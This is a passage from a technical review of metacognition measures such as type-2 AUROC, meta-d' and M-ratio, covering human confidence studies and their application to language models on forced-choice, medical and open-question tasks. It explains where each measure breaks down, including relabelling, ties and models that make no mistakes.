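| Type-2 AUROC | No | None | General level of confidence, if the scale is fine enough |
| Observed divided by expected type-2 AUROC | Yes | Bell curves of equal width | Performance and bias towards one answer |
| Meta-d' | Yes | Bell curves of equal width | General level of confidence and bias towards one answer |
| M-ratio | Yes | Bell curves of equal width | The same as meta-d', and performance |
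| M-ratio from HMeta-d | Yes | Bell curves of equal width, and a prior for the group | The same as M-ratio, and unequal certainty about individuals |
| Normalised metacognitive information | No | None, but confidence must be in bins | Share of answers that are correct |
| Relative metainformation | No, but a fixed set of answers | None about the evidence; assumes the observer picks the likeliest answer | Range of information possible at a given accuracy |

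## How well the measures hold up on human data and in simulations

The formulas show what each measure corrects for if people behave like the observers in signal detection theory. Rahnev made the broadest check of whether people do, comparing 17 measures on six experiments from the Confidence Database, a public collection of studies in which people rated their confidence.

Five of the measures are raw scores: type-2 AUROC, meta-d', gamma, phi, and the difference between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. Another five divide each raw score by the value that signal detection theory predicts for a person with the same d' and criteria, and five more subtract that value instead. The ratios include M-ratio and the ratio of observed to expected type-2 AUROC. The last two measures come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong. *Meta-noise* is how much a person's confidence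 criteria vary from one question to the next, and *meta-uncertainty* is how unsure the person is about the noisiness of their own evidence.

All six experiments used two-choice visual tasks, such as deciding whether a grid held more X's or more O's. The smallest had 10 people who gave 4,900 answers each, and the largest had 484 people who gave 210 each. Rahnev excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 60% or above 95%, or who gave the same answer or the same rating more than 85% of the time. These exclusions removed only 58 of 1,091 people, but they leave little evidence about people who rarely make mistakes or hardly vary their ratings.

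### Validity and precision

Rahnev tested validity by lowering confidence by one point on a few right answers and raising it by one point on a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. In the experiment with the X's and O's, meta-d' averaged 1.14 at first, then 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 after he altered the confidence ratings on 2%, 4% and 6% of the answers. This is a weak test, because weakening the link between confidence and correctness should lower any score based on that link.

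The size of the fall is more informative. Rahnev divided it by the standard deviation of the measure across batches of undamaged answers to measure precision. Altering 2% of answers lowered the average measure by 0.35 standard deviations in batches of 50 answers, 0.50 in batches of 100 and 1.04 in batches of 400. So with 100 answers, a score typically varies by chance about twice as much as this damage lowers it. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, and meta-uncertainty was a little over half as precise as the rest.

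### Dependence on task performance

Three of the experiments included easier and harder questions, so Rahnev could compare scores from the same people at different levels of performance. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number under "performance" means the measure rises when the task gets easier, and a positive number under "confidence" means it rises when people give higher ratings overall. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

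| Measure | Performance: raw | Performance: ratio | Performance: difference | Confidence: raw | Confidence: ratio | Confidence: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Type-2 AUROC | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 | −0.61 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Confidence gap | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

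The raw scores depend so heavily on performance that a difference in type-2 AUROC between two groups of unequal skill is almost no evidence about their self-knowledge. Dividing a score by its predicted value removes most of this dependence but slightly overcorrects, and subtracting the predicted value overcorrects more. Guggenmos explains why subtraction overcorrects using an observer who picks confidence ratings at random. This observer's meta-d' is zero at every level of skill, so meta-d' − d' falls by one whenever d' rises by one, even though self-knowledge hasn't changed.

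The ratio of observed to expected type-2 AUROC has a similar flaw, which may account for part of its −0.39. When confidence ratings are random, the observed value stays at 0.5 while the expected value rises with skill, so the ratio falls. With two confidence levels and the threshold at 1, it drops from 0.82 to 0.61 as d' rises from 1 to 3, while M-ratio stays at zero.

Guggenmos tested whether the same dependence appears across people. From 145 studies in the Confidence Database, he used the 1,757 people who had given at least 400 answers and had a d' above 0.5. He calculated d' from one half of each person's answers and efficiency from the other half, so that the same chance errors would not affect both numbers. M-ratio fell slightly as d' rose, with a regression coefficient of −0.08. The coefficient was −0.17 for the difference measure and −0.19 for M-ratios estimated with the hierarchical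 method. Taking the logarithm of M-ratio brought the coefficient to about zero, though a weak negative correlation remained when he pooled everyone.

His simulations suggest that the relationship between M-ratio and accuracy is curved instead of linear. When he added a fixed level of random noise to the confidence reports, M-ratio was near zero for observers close to chance, peaked at about 80% correct, and then declined slowly. The decline was clear in the human data, but too few people performed near chance to test the rise.

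A correlation across people between task performance and measured metacognition may reflect real differences between them rather than measurement error. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging their answers, or they may put effort into the task at the expense of the judgement. Rahnev avoided this ambiguity by comparing the same people on easy and hard questions, and he also found a small decline.

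### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Simple arithmetic explains why multiple-choice tests make weaker students look less self-aware, as Vuorre and Metcalfe found. Two hypothetical students know exactly which answers they know, and give high confidence to those and low confidence to guesses. One knows 80% of the answers and the other 20%. Each question has four options, so a quarter of their guesses are right.

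Lucky guesses make up 6% of the stronger student's right answers but half of the weaker student's. A lucky guess has the same low rating as a wrong answer, so type-2 AUROC counts the pair as a tie. The stronger student therefore scores 0.97 and the weaker one 0.75. With two options per question, the scores are 0.94 and 0.67. On open questions, where a guess almost never succeeds, both score 1.

Gamma ignores ties, but that helps only if all guesses get the same rating. If the low ratings vary at random, gamma on the four-option test is 0.94 for one student and 0.50 for the other. M-ratio can't be used to correct the comparison, because it requires a two-way choice. A researcher with four-option data can compare test-takers of similar accuracy or ask the questions again without the options.

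### Mixing easy and hard questions

Many vision experiments equalise performance with a *staircase*, which makes the task harder after right answers and easier after mistakes until everyone gets about the same share right. Katyal and Fleming point out that these changes in difficulty are a cue to confidence and inflate M-ratio.

Mixing easy and hard questions can raise type-2 AUROC substantially. Suppose an observer gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and 55 of 100 hard ones, and gives high confidence to every easy question and low confidence to every hard one. Within each set the ratings are constant, so they can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and type-2 AUROC is 0.5. Across all 200 questions it is 0.77, because the observer gives lower confidence to the hard questions, which they get wrong more often.

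Recognising hard questions is useful, and some researchers would count it as metacognition. But it makes scores from different question sets hard to compare, because the same observer will score higher on a set with a wider range of difficulty. Guggenmos adds that a staircase may inflate scores unequally. If patients lose concentration more often than healthy people, the staircase will adjust the difficulty more for them, and their M-ratio will rise for a reason unrelated to insight.

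### Dependence on confidence and on response bias

To test whether a general tendency to be confident affects the measures, Rahnev used a method developed by Xue and colleagues that recodes one set of ratings in two ways. On a four-point scale, the first version merges the two lowest ratings, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 1, 2 and 3. The second merges the two highest, so they become 1, 2, 3 and 3. Both versions come from the same answers and ratings, but average confidence is higher in the second.

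Xue and colleagues found that meta-d' and M-ratio both change under this treatment. Rahnev later found the same in three experiments, and the right-hand half of his results in the table shows that every raw score changes too. Type-2 AUROC was half a standard deviation higher in the more confident version, perhaps because the scale was coarse, while gamma was lower. M-ratio rose by 0.27 standard deviations. A shift of that size is tolerable when two groups use the scale similarly, but it is a problem when one group is much more confident than the other.

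Response bias, the tendency to favour one of the two answers, seems to matter less. In the only suitable experiment, the researchers varied the rewards for each answer and how often each was correct. This strongly shifted people's criteria but had no significant effect on any of the 17 measures. The experiment had ten participants and a two-point confidence scale, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Rahnev calls the result preliminary.

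### Reliability

Ranking people by metacognitive ability requires a measure that gives the same person similar scores each time. *Split-half reliability* is the correlation between scores from two halves of the same session, usually the odd- and even-numbered answers. *Test-retest reliability* compares scores from different days.

In simulations by Guggenmos, the reliability of M-ratio depended heavily on how hard the task was. With 400 to 600 answers, the correlation between two simulated sessions was about 0.8 for observers who got 80% right and about 0.4 for those who got 60% right. At 60% accuracy, 1,000 answers raised the correlation only to 0.6. In the human data, reliability was 0.6 or less with fewer than 400 answers, around 0.7 with 400 to 600, and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls these figures test-retest reliabilities, but they are split-half reliabilities because they compare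 halves of the same data.

Among studies with at least 400 answers per person, reliability averaged 0.83 when people gave their answer and their confidence in a single response, compared with 0.51 when they rated their confidence afterwards.

Rahnev reports much higher split-half figures. With 100 answers in each half, every measure exceeded 0.83, and the average was 0.86. He attributes the gap to his choice of experiments, since he analysed one difficulty level at a time while many studies in the Confidence Database mix conditions. That may be right, but with 50 answers in each half his average was only 0.42. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, the standard one for lengthening a test, doubling the answers would raise that to about 0.60, well below the 0.86 he reports. His minimum of 100 answers may therefore be too low.

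Reliability across days was far worse. In the one experiment that allowed the comparison, 70 people did the same task on six days. For M-ratio, the correlation between days was 0.23 with 100 answers per day and 0.42 with 400. No ratio, difference or model-based measure reached 0.5. The raw scores were more reliable, with correlations of up to 0.75 for the confidence gap, but they also depend on d', which had a correlation of 0.84. Their higher reliability may come partly or wholly from measuring skill at the task.

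A measure that ranks people unreliably can still detect a change when the same people do two versions of a task. Reliability here is a correlation across people, so it depends on how much they differ as well as on how noisy the scores are.

### When confidence arises in another way

M-ratio is based on the assumption that confidence comes from a fresh draw of evidence, separate from the one that determined the answer. This draw comes from a bell curve truncated so that the evidence always falls on the side of the answer given.

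*Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) tests what happens when this assumption is false by simulating data from six models of confidence. Under the truncated model, M-ratio stayed the same when task performance, the main criterion or the confidence criteria changed. Under each of the other five, M-ratio varied with all three in at least some settings. When the simulations used settings fitted to real people, M-ratio's correlations with these three ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the model and the settings. A difference in M-ratio between two conditions may therefore come from a difference in skill or caution.

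One alternative shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer with a d' of 2 answers from one piece of evidence and bases confidence on a second, equally good and independent piece. The second piece can contradict the answer, because nothing cuts off its bell curve. The observer gives high confidence when it supports the answer by more than a threshold. Working backwards to meta-d' gives these results:

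| Threshold | Answers with high confidence | Meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 3.21 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 42% | 2.81 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.58 | 1.29 |

The evidence behind the ratings is equally good in every row, while the observer becomes more cautious. A psychologist comparing the first row with the last would wrongly conclude that efficiency had dropped by a fifth. Skill has little effect on M-ratio in this model. With the threshold at 1, raising d' from 1 to 3 lowers M-ratio only from 1.42 to 1.38. M-ratio is distorted differently under other models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

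So far, the evidence suggests that people do not fit the truncated model. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared it with ten alternatives on 13 experiments, and in every experiment at least one alternative fitted better. The best model varied with the task. When people judged briefly flashed patterns, faint patterns or moving dots, the best models combined evidence about the answer with a separate sense of how reliable that evidence was. When they compared the lengths of lines, the best model used independent, untruncated evidence for confidence, like the observer in the table. When they compared numbers of dots, the evidence behind the answer explained confidence by itself.

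### Why M-ratio remains the default

Rausch concludes that psychologists are wrong to rely on M-ratio so widely. Rahnev knew of many earlier criticisms and still recommends it as the default. He argues that critics rarely put the alternatives through the same tests, and when he did, none clearly outperformed M-ratio. The raw scores, the difference scores and the type-2 AUROC ratio depend too much on performance. The ratio based on the confidence gap depends too much on overall confidence, and meta-uncertainty is too noisy. Meta-noise and the ratios based on gamma and phi performed about as well as M-ratio, but researchers have far less experience with them. Rahnev expects model-based measures such as meta-noise to replace M-ratio eventually.

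The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a better-fitting model shows that M-ratio's assumption is wrong but doesn't show how large the resulting errors are. Rahnev measured some of those errors directly and found them small, but all his evidence comes from people making simple visual judgements. When nobody knows how confidence arises, as with a language model or an unfamiliar kind of task, the errors could be anywhere in the range found in the simulations.

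For the recommendation to apply, even a two-choice task should preferably have questions of a single difficulty and give a d' above 1. Rahnev also warns against reading a ratio below 1 as proof that information was lost between the answer and the rating, or a ratio above 1 as proof that some was gained, because mixed difficulty and unsteady confidence criteria can shift the ratio.

### Checks for any study

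Rahnev recommends at least 100 answers per person for comparing conditions within the same people and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. Guggenmos also arrives at 400. With fewer than 600 answers, he advises limiting M-ratio to the range from 0 to 1.6 so that a few extreme values don't dominate. He also recommends setting the difficulty so that people get about 80% of answers right.

When two groups differ in accuracy, matching their accuracy works best if each group answers questions of a single difficulty. If that is impossible, researchers can include d' in the analysis, calculated from separate answers as Guggenmos did. However, if skill and self-knowledge really are related, adjusting for one removes part of the other.

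Each measure has its own errors, so more than one is needed, and the best pairs have opposite errors. An easier task raises raw scores and lowers difference scores, so if both rise, better performance is an unlikely explanation. Greater confidence moves M-ratio and meta-noise scores in opposite directions, so they are a useful pair when one group is more confident than the other. M-ratio can't be used on questions without a two-way choice, so comparisons on those questions have to rely mostly on matched accuracy.

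## Forced-choice experiments on language models

Meta-d' requires two kinds of stimulus and two possible answers, which few tests of language models provide. Servajean and Servajean (2026) met this requirement in *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (also circulated as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*). They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all from 2025. Each model saw one sentence per conversation, and a single prompt asked it to choose one of two answers and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

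The model performed three tasks. In the sentiment task, it judged whether a sentence or fragment was positive or negative, and the correct answers came from human labels in the public dataset SST-2. In the source task, it judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing. For the third task, the researchers took sentences containing "the", deleted one "the" from each with a probability of one half, and asked the model whether a word was missing.

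After running simulations, Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences for each sentiment estimate, twice as many as for the other estimates. About 95% of the answers were correct, so each sentiment estimate still included only about 1,000 mistakes. One figure caption gives sentence totals a tenth as large, but the published intervals for d' are as narrow as the larger totals would produce.

| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC | Type-2 AUROC on an unlimited scale |
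|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Source | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Source | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Source | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
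| Deleted "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Deleted "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The last column gives the calculated type-2 AUROC that an unbiased ideal observer with the same meta-d' would score if the confidence scale had unlimited levels.

All nine M-ratios are below 1, and by clearly more than the roughly 5% that Servajean and Servajean treated as too small to matter. On sentiment, GPT-5 and Mistral were more efficient than DeepSeek, by 0.16 and 0.20 respectively. On source, GPT-5 was more efficient than DeepSeek by 0.21. The other differences between models were either not significant or too uncertain to judge. GPT-5 and DeepSeek each had about the same efficiency on every task, but Mistral's was 0.13 lower on source than on sentiment and 0.20 lower on the deleted "the", so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on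 another.

GPT-5 reasoned before it answered, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode switched off, so the advantage could come from the model or from the reasoning. Wrong labels may also have affected the results. If 1% of the sentiment labels were wrong, up to 200 of the roughly 1,000 apparent mistakes would be right answers, many of them confident, which would lower meta-d' even for a model with perfect insight.

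### When type-2 AUROC and M-ratio disagree

DeepSeek has a type-2 AUROC of 0.80 and an M-ratio of 0.69 on the sentiment task. Mistral has a much lower AUROC on the source task, 0.67, but a higher M-ratio, 0.77. Under Servajean and Servajean's general argument, a difference in skill would explain this, since DeepSeek's d' was 3.24 and Mistral's was 2.30.

If DeepSeek had kept its M-ratio of 0.69 but had a d' of 2.30, its meta-d' would have been 1.60. On an unlimited scale, its type-2 AUROC would have been 0.75 instead of 0.83. By this estimate, the difference in skill accounts for about 0.08 of the 0.14 gap.

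Ties account for much of the rest. The models used the full confidence scale on sentiment but not on the other two tasks, and Mistral used essentially only two ratings on the deleted "the". Fewer ratings mean more ties, so if ties matter, the observed scores should be close to those in the last column for sentiment and further below them for the other tasks. The shortfall is indeed at most 0.04 for every model on sentiment and at least 0.07 for every model on source and the deleted "the".

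Ties lower DeepSeek's score on sentiment by about 0.02 and Mistral's score on source by about 0.10, which widens the gap by 0.08. Mistral's higher efficiency narrows it by about 0.02. Skill and ties therefore contribute about equally to the gap, and with equal skill and an unlimited rating scale, Mistral would have scored higher. Having only two ratings is enough to lower a score this much. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d' could score at most 0.71 with two ratings, and would score 0.67 if the threshold between them were poorly placed.

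GPT-5 and Mistral had almost the same d' on the sentiment task, so skill can't explain the differences in their other scores. GPT-5 had the higher type-2 AUROC, 0.87 to 0.85, with 95% intervals that don't overlap, but Mistral had the higher meta-d' and an M-ratio at least as good. How the two models spread their ratings over the scale could explain this. The shortfalls could also arise partly because the evidence doesn't follow bell curves, but that alone wouldn't explain why they are larger on the tasks where the models used less of the scale.

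On the deleted "the", DeepSeek and Mistral have type-2 AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.55, which look close to guessing. But their M-ratios are about 0.7, similar to DeepSeek's on sentiment, where its AUROC was 0.80. The M-ratios are the fairer guide to how efficiently the models judged their answers. Still, a user who sees only the stated ratings gets the poor separation that the AUROC describes, and can't see the finer signal that meta-d' is used to infer. M-ratio can also depend on the rating scale, since *Rescaling confidence* found that changing the scale's design can change a model's measured efficiency.

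### Warning a model about risk

In another experiment, Servajean and Servajean dropped the confidence ratings and told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. They measured the criterion c, which here is positive when a model favours the first answer and negative when it favours the second.

GPT-5 responded strongly to the warnings. On source, its criterion was −1.21 when the first answer was risky, −0.13 without a warning, and 1.00 when the second answer was risky. For an observer with a fixed d' of 2.3, moving the criterion from −0.13 to 1.00 cuts the share of second-type sentences identified from 90% to 56%, and the share of first-type sentences mislabeled from 15% to under 2%. Overall accuracy falls from 87% to 77%, which may be worth it if mislabeling first-type sentences is very harmful.

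DeepSeek and Mistral also usually moved in the right direction, but less far and less consistently. Mistral's criterion on source was 0.15 with a warning about the second answer and 0.17 without one.

A model could appear cautious by switching some of its risky answers to safe ones at random. That would weaken the link between its answers and the sentences, which would lower d'. In the example, reducing the 90% to 56% this way would lower d' from 2.3 to about 1.5. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the change in d' was either not significant or inconclusive, which suggests that the models mostly applied their extra caution to doubtful sentences. The main exception was GPT-5 on the deleted "the", where d' differed by about 40% between some conditions.

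The ability to shift its criterion is useful to a model, but it isn't metacognitive sensitivity. A model can shift its criterion a long way even if its confidence ratings don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Judging whether the shift is the right size would require an exact penalty for each kind of mistake.

In one abstention experiment, a model ranked its answers well but used a poor threshold for withholding them. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which of two noise patches had the higher contrast. They then told it to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of its answers. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were correct, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld. The researchers call the policy near-optimal because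 it closely matched a simple cut-off on the model's internal confidence, but that cut-off was far too strict for the 60% instruction.

### A medical test with very few mistakes

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, applied the two-choice design to medical diagnosis. The models read invented case descriptions, decided whether each patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to cognitive problems caused by depression, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence and made some cases conflicting or incomplete.

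The experiment used 45 cases, each presented with three wordings of the prompt. Nine cases were deliberately ambiguous and had no right answer, which left 36 cases and 108 scored answers per model. The design suits meta-d' because it has two kinds of case and two possible answers. The sample is about a hundredth the size of Servajean and Servajean's.

| Model | Share correct | Mistakes in 108 answers | Type-2 AUROC |
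|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

Nazzal concludes that newer or nominally stronger models don't necessarily judge their answers better, but the data are too thin to rank most of these models. GPT-5 made only six mistakes, so each determines a sixth of its type-2 AUROC. If GPT-5 had been more confident in one mistake than in every right answer, instead of less confident, its score would have been 0.17 lower. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini. The low score for GPT-5-nano is better supported because it is based on 31 mistakes, though these aren't all independent because each case appears three times.

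The detailed results for GPT-4.1-nano, the main model in the study, list only seven mistakes and a score of 0.876, slightly different from the figures in the comparison of models. All seven mistakes were in moderate Alzheimer cases, five with conflicting evidence and two with missing information. This is a narrow basis for the score, much of which may come from the model giving lower confidence to harder cases, although Nazzal found that right answers still had about 5 points more confidence after adjusting for the strength and quality of the evidence.

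GPT-4.1-nano got only 44% of the moderate Alzheimer cases with conflicting evidence right but reported an average confidence of 73%. Across all the cases, missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, while conflicting information had no significant effect. The pattern is clinically plausible because depression can accompany Alzheimer's disease and a model may give signs of depression too much weight. But the conflicting group contains only three cases, each shown three times.

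The study also reports a d' of 3.46, a meta-d' of 1.07 and an M-ratio of 0.31 for GPT-4.1-nano, and calls the efficiency analysis exploratory. That analysis is too unreliable to show that the model failed to use most of its information when rating its confidence. The model never labelled a depression case as Alzheimer's, so there were no real confidence ratings for that error, and the d' depends on a correction that replaces a false-alarm rate of zero with 0.9%. The meta-d' also conflicts with the model's type-2 AUROC of 0.876, because an unbiased ideal observer with a d' of 1.07 can't score above about 0.67, even on an unlimited confidence scale.

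### A model that makes no mistakes

GPT-5.5 got all 108 answers right, so its type-2 AUROC is undefined. With no wrong answers to pair with the right ones, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The experiment couldn't test whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so recording the result as 1 (perfect separation) or 0.5 (chance) would be misleading.

Other measures of confidence are still usable. GPT-5.5 was underconfident on this test, with an average confidence of 79%, about 21 points below its accuracy. Its confidence also varied with the strength and quality of the evidence, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it would be less confident when wrong.

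Because GPT-5.5 made no mistakes on these 108 cases, meta-d' can't measure how well it tells its right answers from its wrong ones, though software may still produce a number. Adding half an answer to empty cells would give the model a d' of about 4.7, but the researcher would have added every mistake used to estimate its meta-d'. Normalised metacognitive information fails as well, because it divides by the entropy of correctness, which is zero when every answer is right.

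More questions may produce some mistakes to analyse, since a model that gets 108 right in a row could still have a true error rate of nearly 3%, even if its answers are independent. Nazzal recommends harder cases near the boundary between the two diagnoses. These would produce mistakes, but the resulting score would not be comparable with the weaker models' scores on the original set. This problem affects the best models first and will become more common as models improve.

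Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) ran into the same limit with a memory task in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. Six open models either repeated a word from a prompt or produced one of their own, then judged which had happened and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. When they judged immediately, all six models recognised every word they had produced. The researchers therefore calculated type-2 AUROC only for words from the prompt, and even on those several models made no mistakes. They also treated the score as undefined when a model gave every answer the same confidence. By the usual definition that score is 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so leaving these results out hides cases where the ratings were uninformative.

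A harder version of the task delayed the judgements until the model had gone through a whole list of words. Llama 3.3, the best of the six models at this version, had a d' of 2.01 on short lists. When the researchers told it after each answer whether it was right, its d' rose to 2.28, but its type-2 AUROC was 0.34, well below chance. Taken at face value, this AUROC means the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

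The way Ranjan and colleagues calculated the scores weakens that reading. They calculated them separately for each list, which had only ten test answers, and then averaged them over 200 lists. Ten right answers out of ten give a d' of about 2.8 after the standard correction, so a d' of 2.28 means very few mistakes per list. Type-2 AUROC can't be calculated for a list without mistakes, so those lists drop out of the average.

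The score also combines results for both kinds of word. If most mistakes involve one kind, and the model is generally more confident about that kind, the combined score can fall below 0.5 even when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each kind. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in confidence between the two kinds. Among words from the prompt, feedback strengthened the link between Llama's confidence and its accuracy.

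### Where a model's noise comes from

The bell curves of signal detection theory describe noise, such as the variation in evidence when a person looks at the same faint pattern twice. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a deterministic model has no such noise, because identical inputs produce identical outputs. Its evidence varies only from item to item, so in the sentiment task the curves describe the collection of sentences as much as the model. A collection that mixes obvious and ambiguous sentences may not produce bell curves at all, and M-ratio could then change with the dataset even if the model stayed the same.

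Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the theory can still describe such a model. The tasks were to compare contrast, compare the sizes of two circles, and decide whether a shape was angular or round. To create variation, they made many images for each strength of evidence that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the exact pattern of noise or the position of a circle. They measured internal confidence as the gap between the scores the model gives its two possible answers just before it responds.

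The theory makes two demanding predictions. Among images of equal difficulty, answers with a larger gap should be right more often. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap should also grow for right answers but shrink for wrong ones, because errors on easy images should fall only just on the wrong side of the criterion. Qwen 2.5 7B's results matched both predictions on all three tasks. Results were similar for two Gemma models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the tasks analysed, except that Gemma 3's gap for wrong answers on the contrast task stayed flat.

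The pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had the larger population, although it got only 61.8% right. This suggests that the theory can apply to recalled facts as well as images, provided there are two answers and a measurable difference between them. However, this evidence is about internal confidence, whereas Servajean and Servajean measured verbalised confidence, which may involve further steps.

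The fit was worse on more complex questions. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen and Gemini blurred scenes of coloured objects and asked whether a certain object was present or whether two groups had the same number of objects. At a given level of blur, a larger gap still predicted a right answer, but the gap for wrong answers stayed flat or grew as the image became clearer. They don't count this as a failure of the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it is unclear what pattern the theory should predict. The same uncertainty applies to M-ratio, because its formula assumes a single scale of evidence, which a question may lack even if it has only two possible answers.

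Most questions people ask language models aren't a choice between two answers. Servajean and Servajean note that their experiments don't address hallucinations, in which a model states something false as undisputed fact. In their tasks, a model could choose the wrong label but not invent an answer.

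## Studies that apply the measures to questions without a two-way choice

Most benchmarks for language models use either open questions or questions with four options. Type-2 AUROC and normalised metacognitive information can be applied to both without modification, but meta-d' requires two kinds of stimulus and a two-way choice, which these benchmarks don't have.

Some researchers create the two kinds of stimulus that meta-d' requires by treating right answers as one kind and wrong answers as the other. They then split the confidence scale at a cutoff and treat the side each rating falls on as the model's choice. These choices give d', and the finer ratings on each side of the cutoff give meta-d'. Both numbers therefore come from the same table of confidence against correctness.

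### Why relabelling pushes M-ratio towards 1

Suppose two models each answer 2,000 open questions, get half of them right and rate their confidence from 1 to 4.

| | Confidence 1 | Confidence 2 | Confidence 3 | Confidence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, right answers | 67 | 242 | 383 | 308 |
| Model D, wrong answers | 308 | 383 | 242 | 67 |
| Model E, right answers | 23 | 136 | 341 | 500 |
| Model E, wrong answers | 500 | 341 | 136 | 23 |

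Relabelling D's answers turns a confidence of 3 or 4 into the response "right" and a confidence of 1 or 2 into the response "wrong". The hit rate is then 691/1,000 and the false-alarm rate is 309/1,000, so d' is 1.0. Among the answers rated 3 or 4, the share rated 4 is 308/691 = 0.446 for right answers and 67/309 = 0.217 for wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 and a threshold of 1 has the same rates, so meta-d' is also 1.0. The lower half of the scale is a mirror image and gives the same result.

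For E, the same steps give a d' of 2.0 and a meta-d' of 2.0. Both models therefore have an M-ratio of 1, although E's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better, with a type-2 AUROC of 0.90 against 0.74 for D.

The counts for each model come from two bell curves of equal width, one standard deviation apart for D and two for E. Any other distance would also give a ratio of 1, so a model whose curves lay a tenth of a standard deviation apart would look perfectly efficient even though its confidence carried almost no information. In a real two-way task, d' measures skill at the task, and confidence can be poor even when d' is high. After relabelling, d' measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, so dividing by it removes what the researcher wanted to measure.

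The ratio of meta-d' to d' moves away from 1 when the two curves differ in width or aren't bell-shaped. It then measures how well the outer confidence levels separate right from wrong answers, relative to how well the middle cut does. That describes the shape of the confidence distribution, not how much of its knowledge a model uses. The ratio also varies by chance, because both are noisy estimates of nearly the same quantity.

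*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* takes a milder view. It says researchers can apply meta-d' to open questions by relabelling, but warns that some of the method's assumptions may then fail and notes that other authors avoid the practice for this reason. Relabelled d' or meta-d' may be usable alone as a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, in units of standard deviations. But meeting the assumptions doesn't make the ratio usable, because D and E meet all of them and both still score 1.

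### Four models and two measures

The clearest real example is Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which has gone through three versions with different conclusions. It covers four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, and Llama 3 8B with and without training to follow instructions. Each model answered 5,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, which come from real web searches. The models answered every question at seven settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, for a total of 224,000 answers. The paper measures confidence by the average log probability of an answer's tokens.

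Version 1 ranked the models by relabelled M-ratio. Because of the problem above, version 2, dated 15 July 2026, replaced that measure with normalised metacognitive information, calculated from the same answers. The table shows results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1. All of them predate version 3, which corrected the marking, so they illustrate the choice of measure and are not current estimates.

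| Model | Marked correct | Type-2 AUROC | d' in version 1 | M-ratio in version 1 | Normalised information in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 42.7% | 0.855 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.328 |
| Llama base | 42.8% | 0.839 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.292 |
| Llama Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.276 |
| Gemma Instruct | 60.0% | 0.747 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.143 |

The d' column shows that relabelling went wrong. Mistral has the highest d' but got the fewest questions right, and Gemma has the lowest d' but got the most right. d' instead follows type-2 AUROC. Two bell curves of equal width would produce the four AUROCs if they were 1.50, 1.40, 1.35 and 0.94 standard deviations apart, close to the four values of d'.

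The M-ratios all lie between 0.85 and 1.05. Cacioli found that their order almost matched that of the spread of confidence among wrong answers divided by its spread among right answers (a rank correlation of 0.95). With only four models, this is weak evidence by itself, but it is what the argument about shape predicts.

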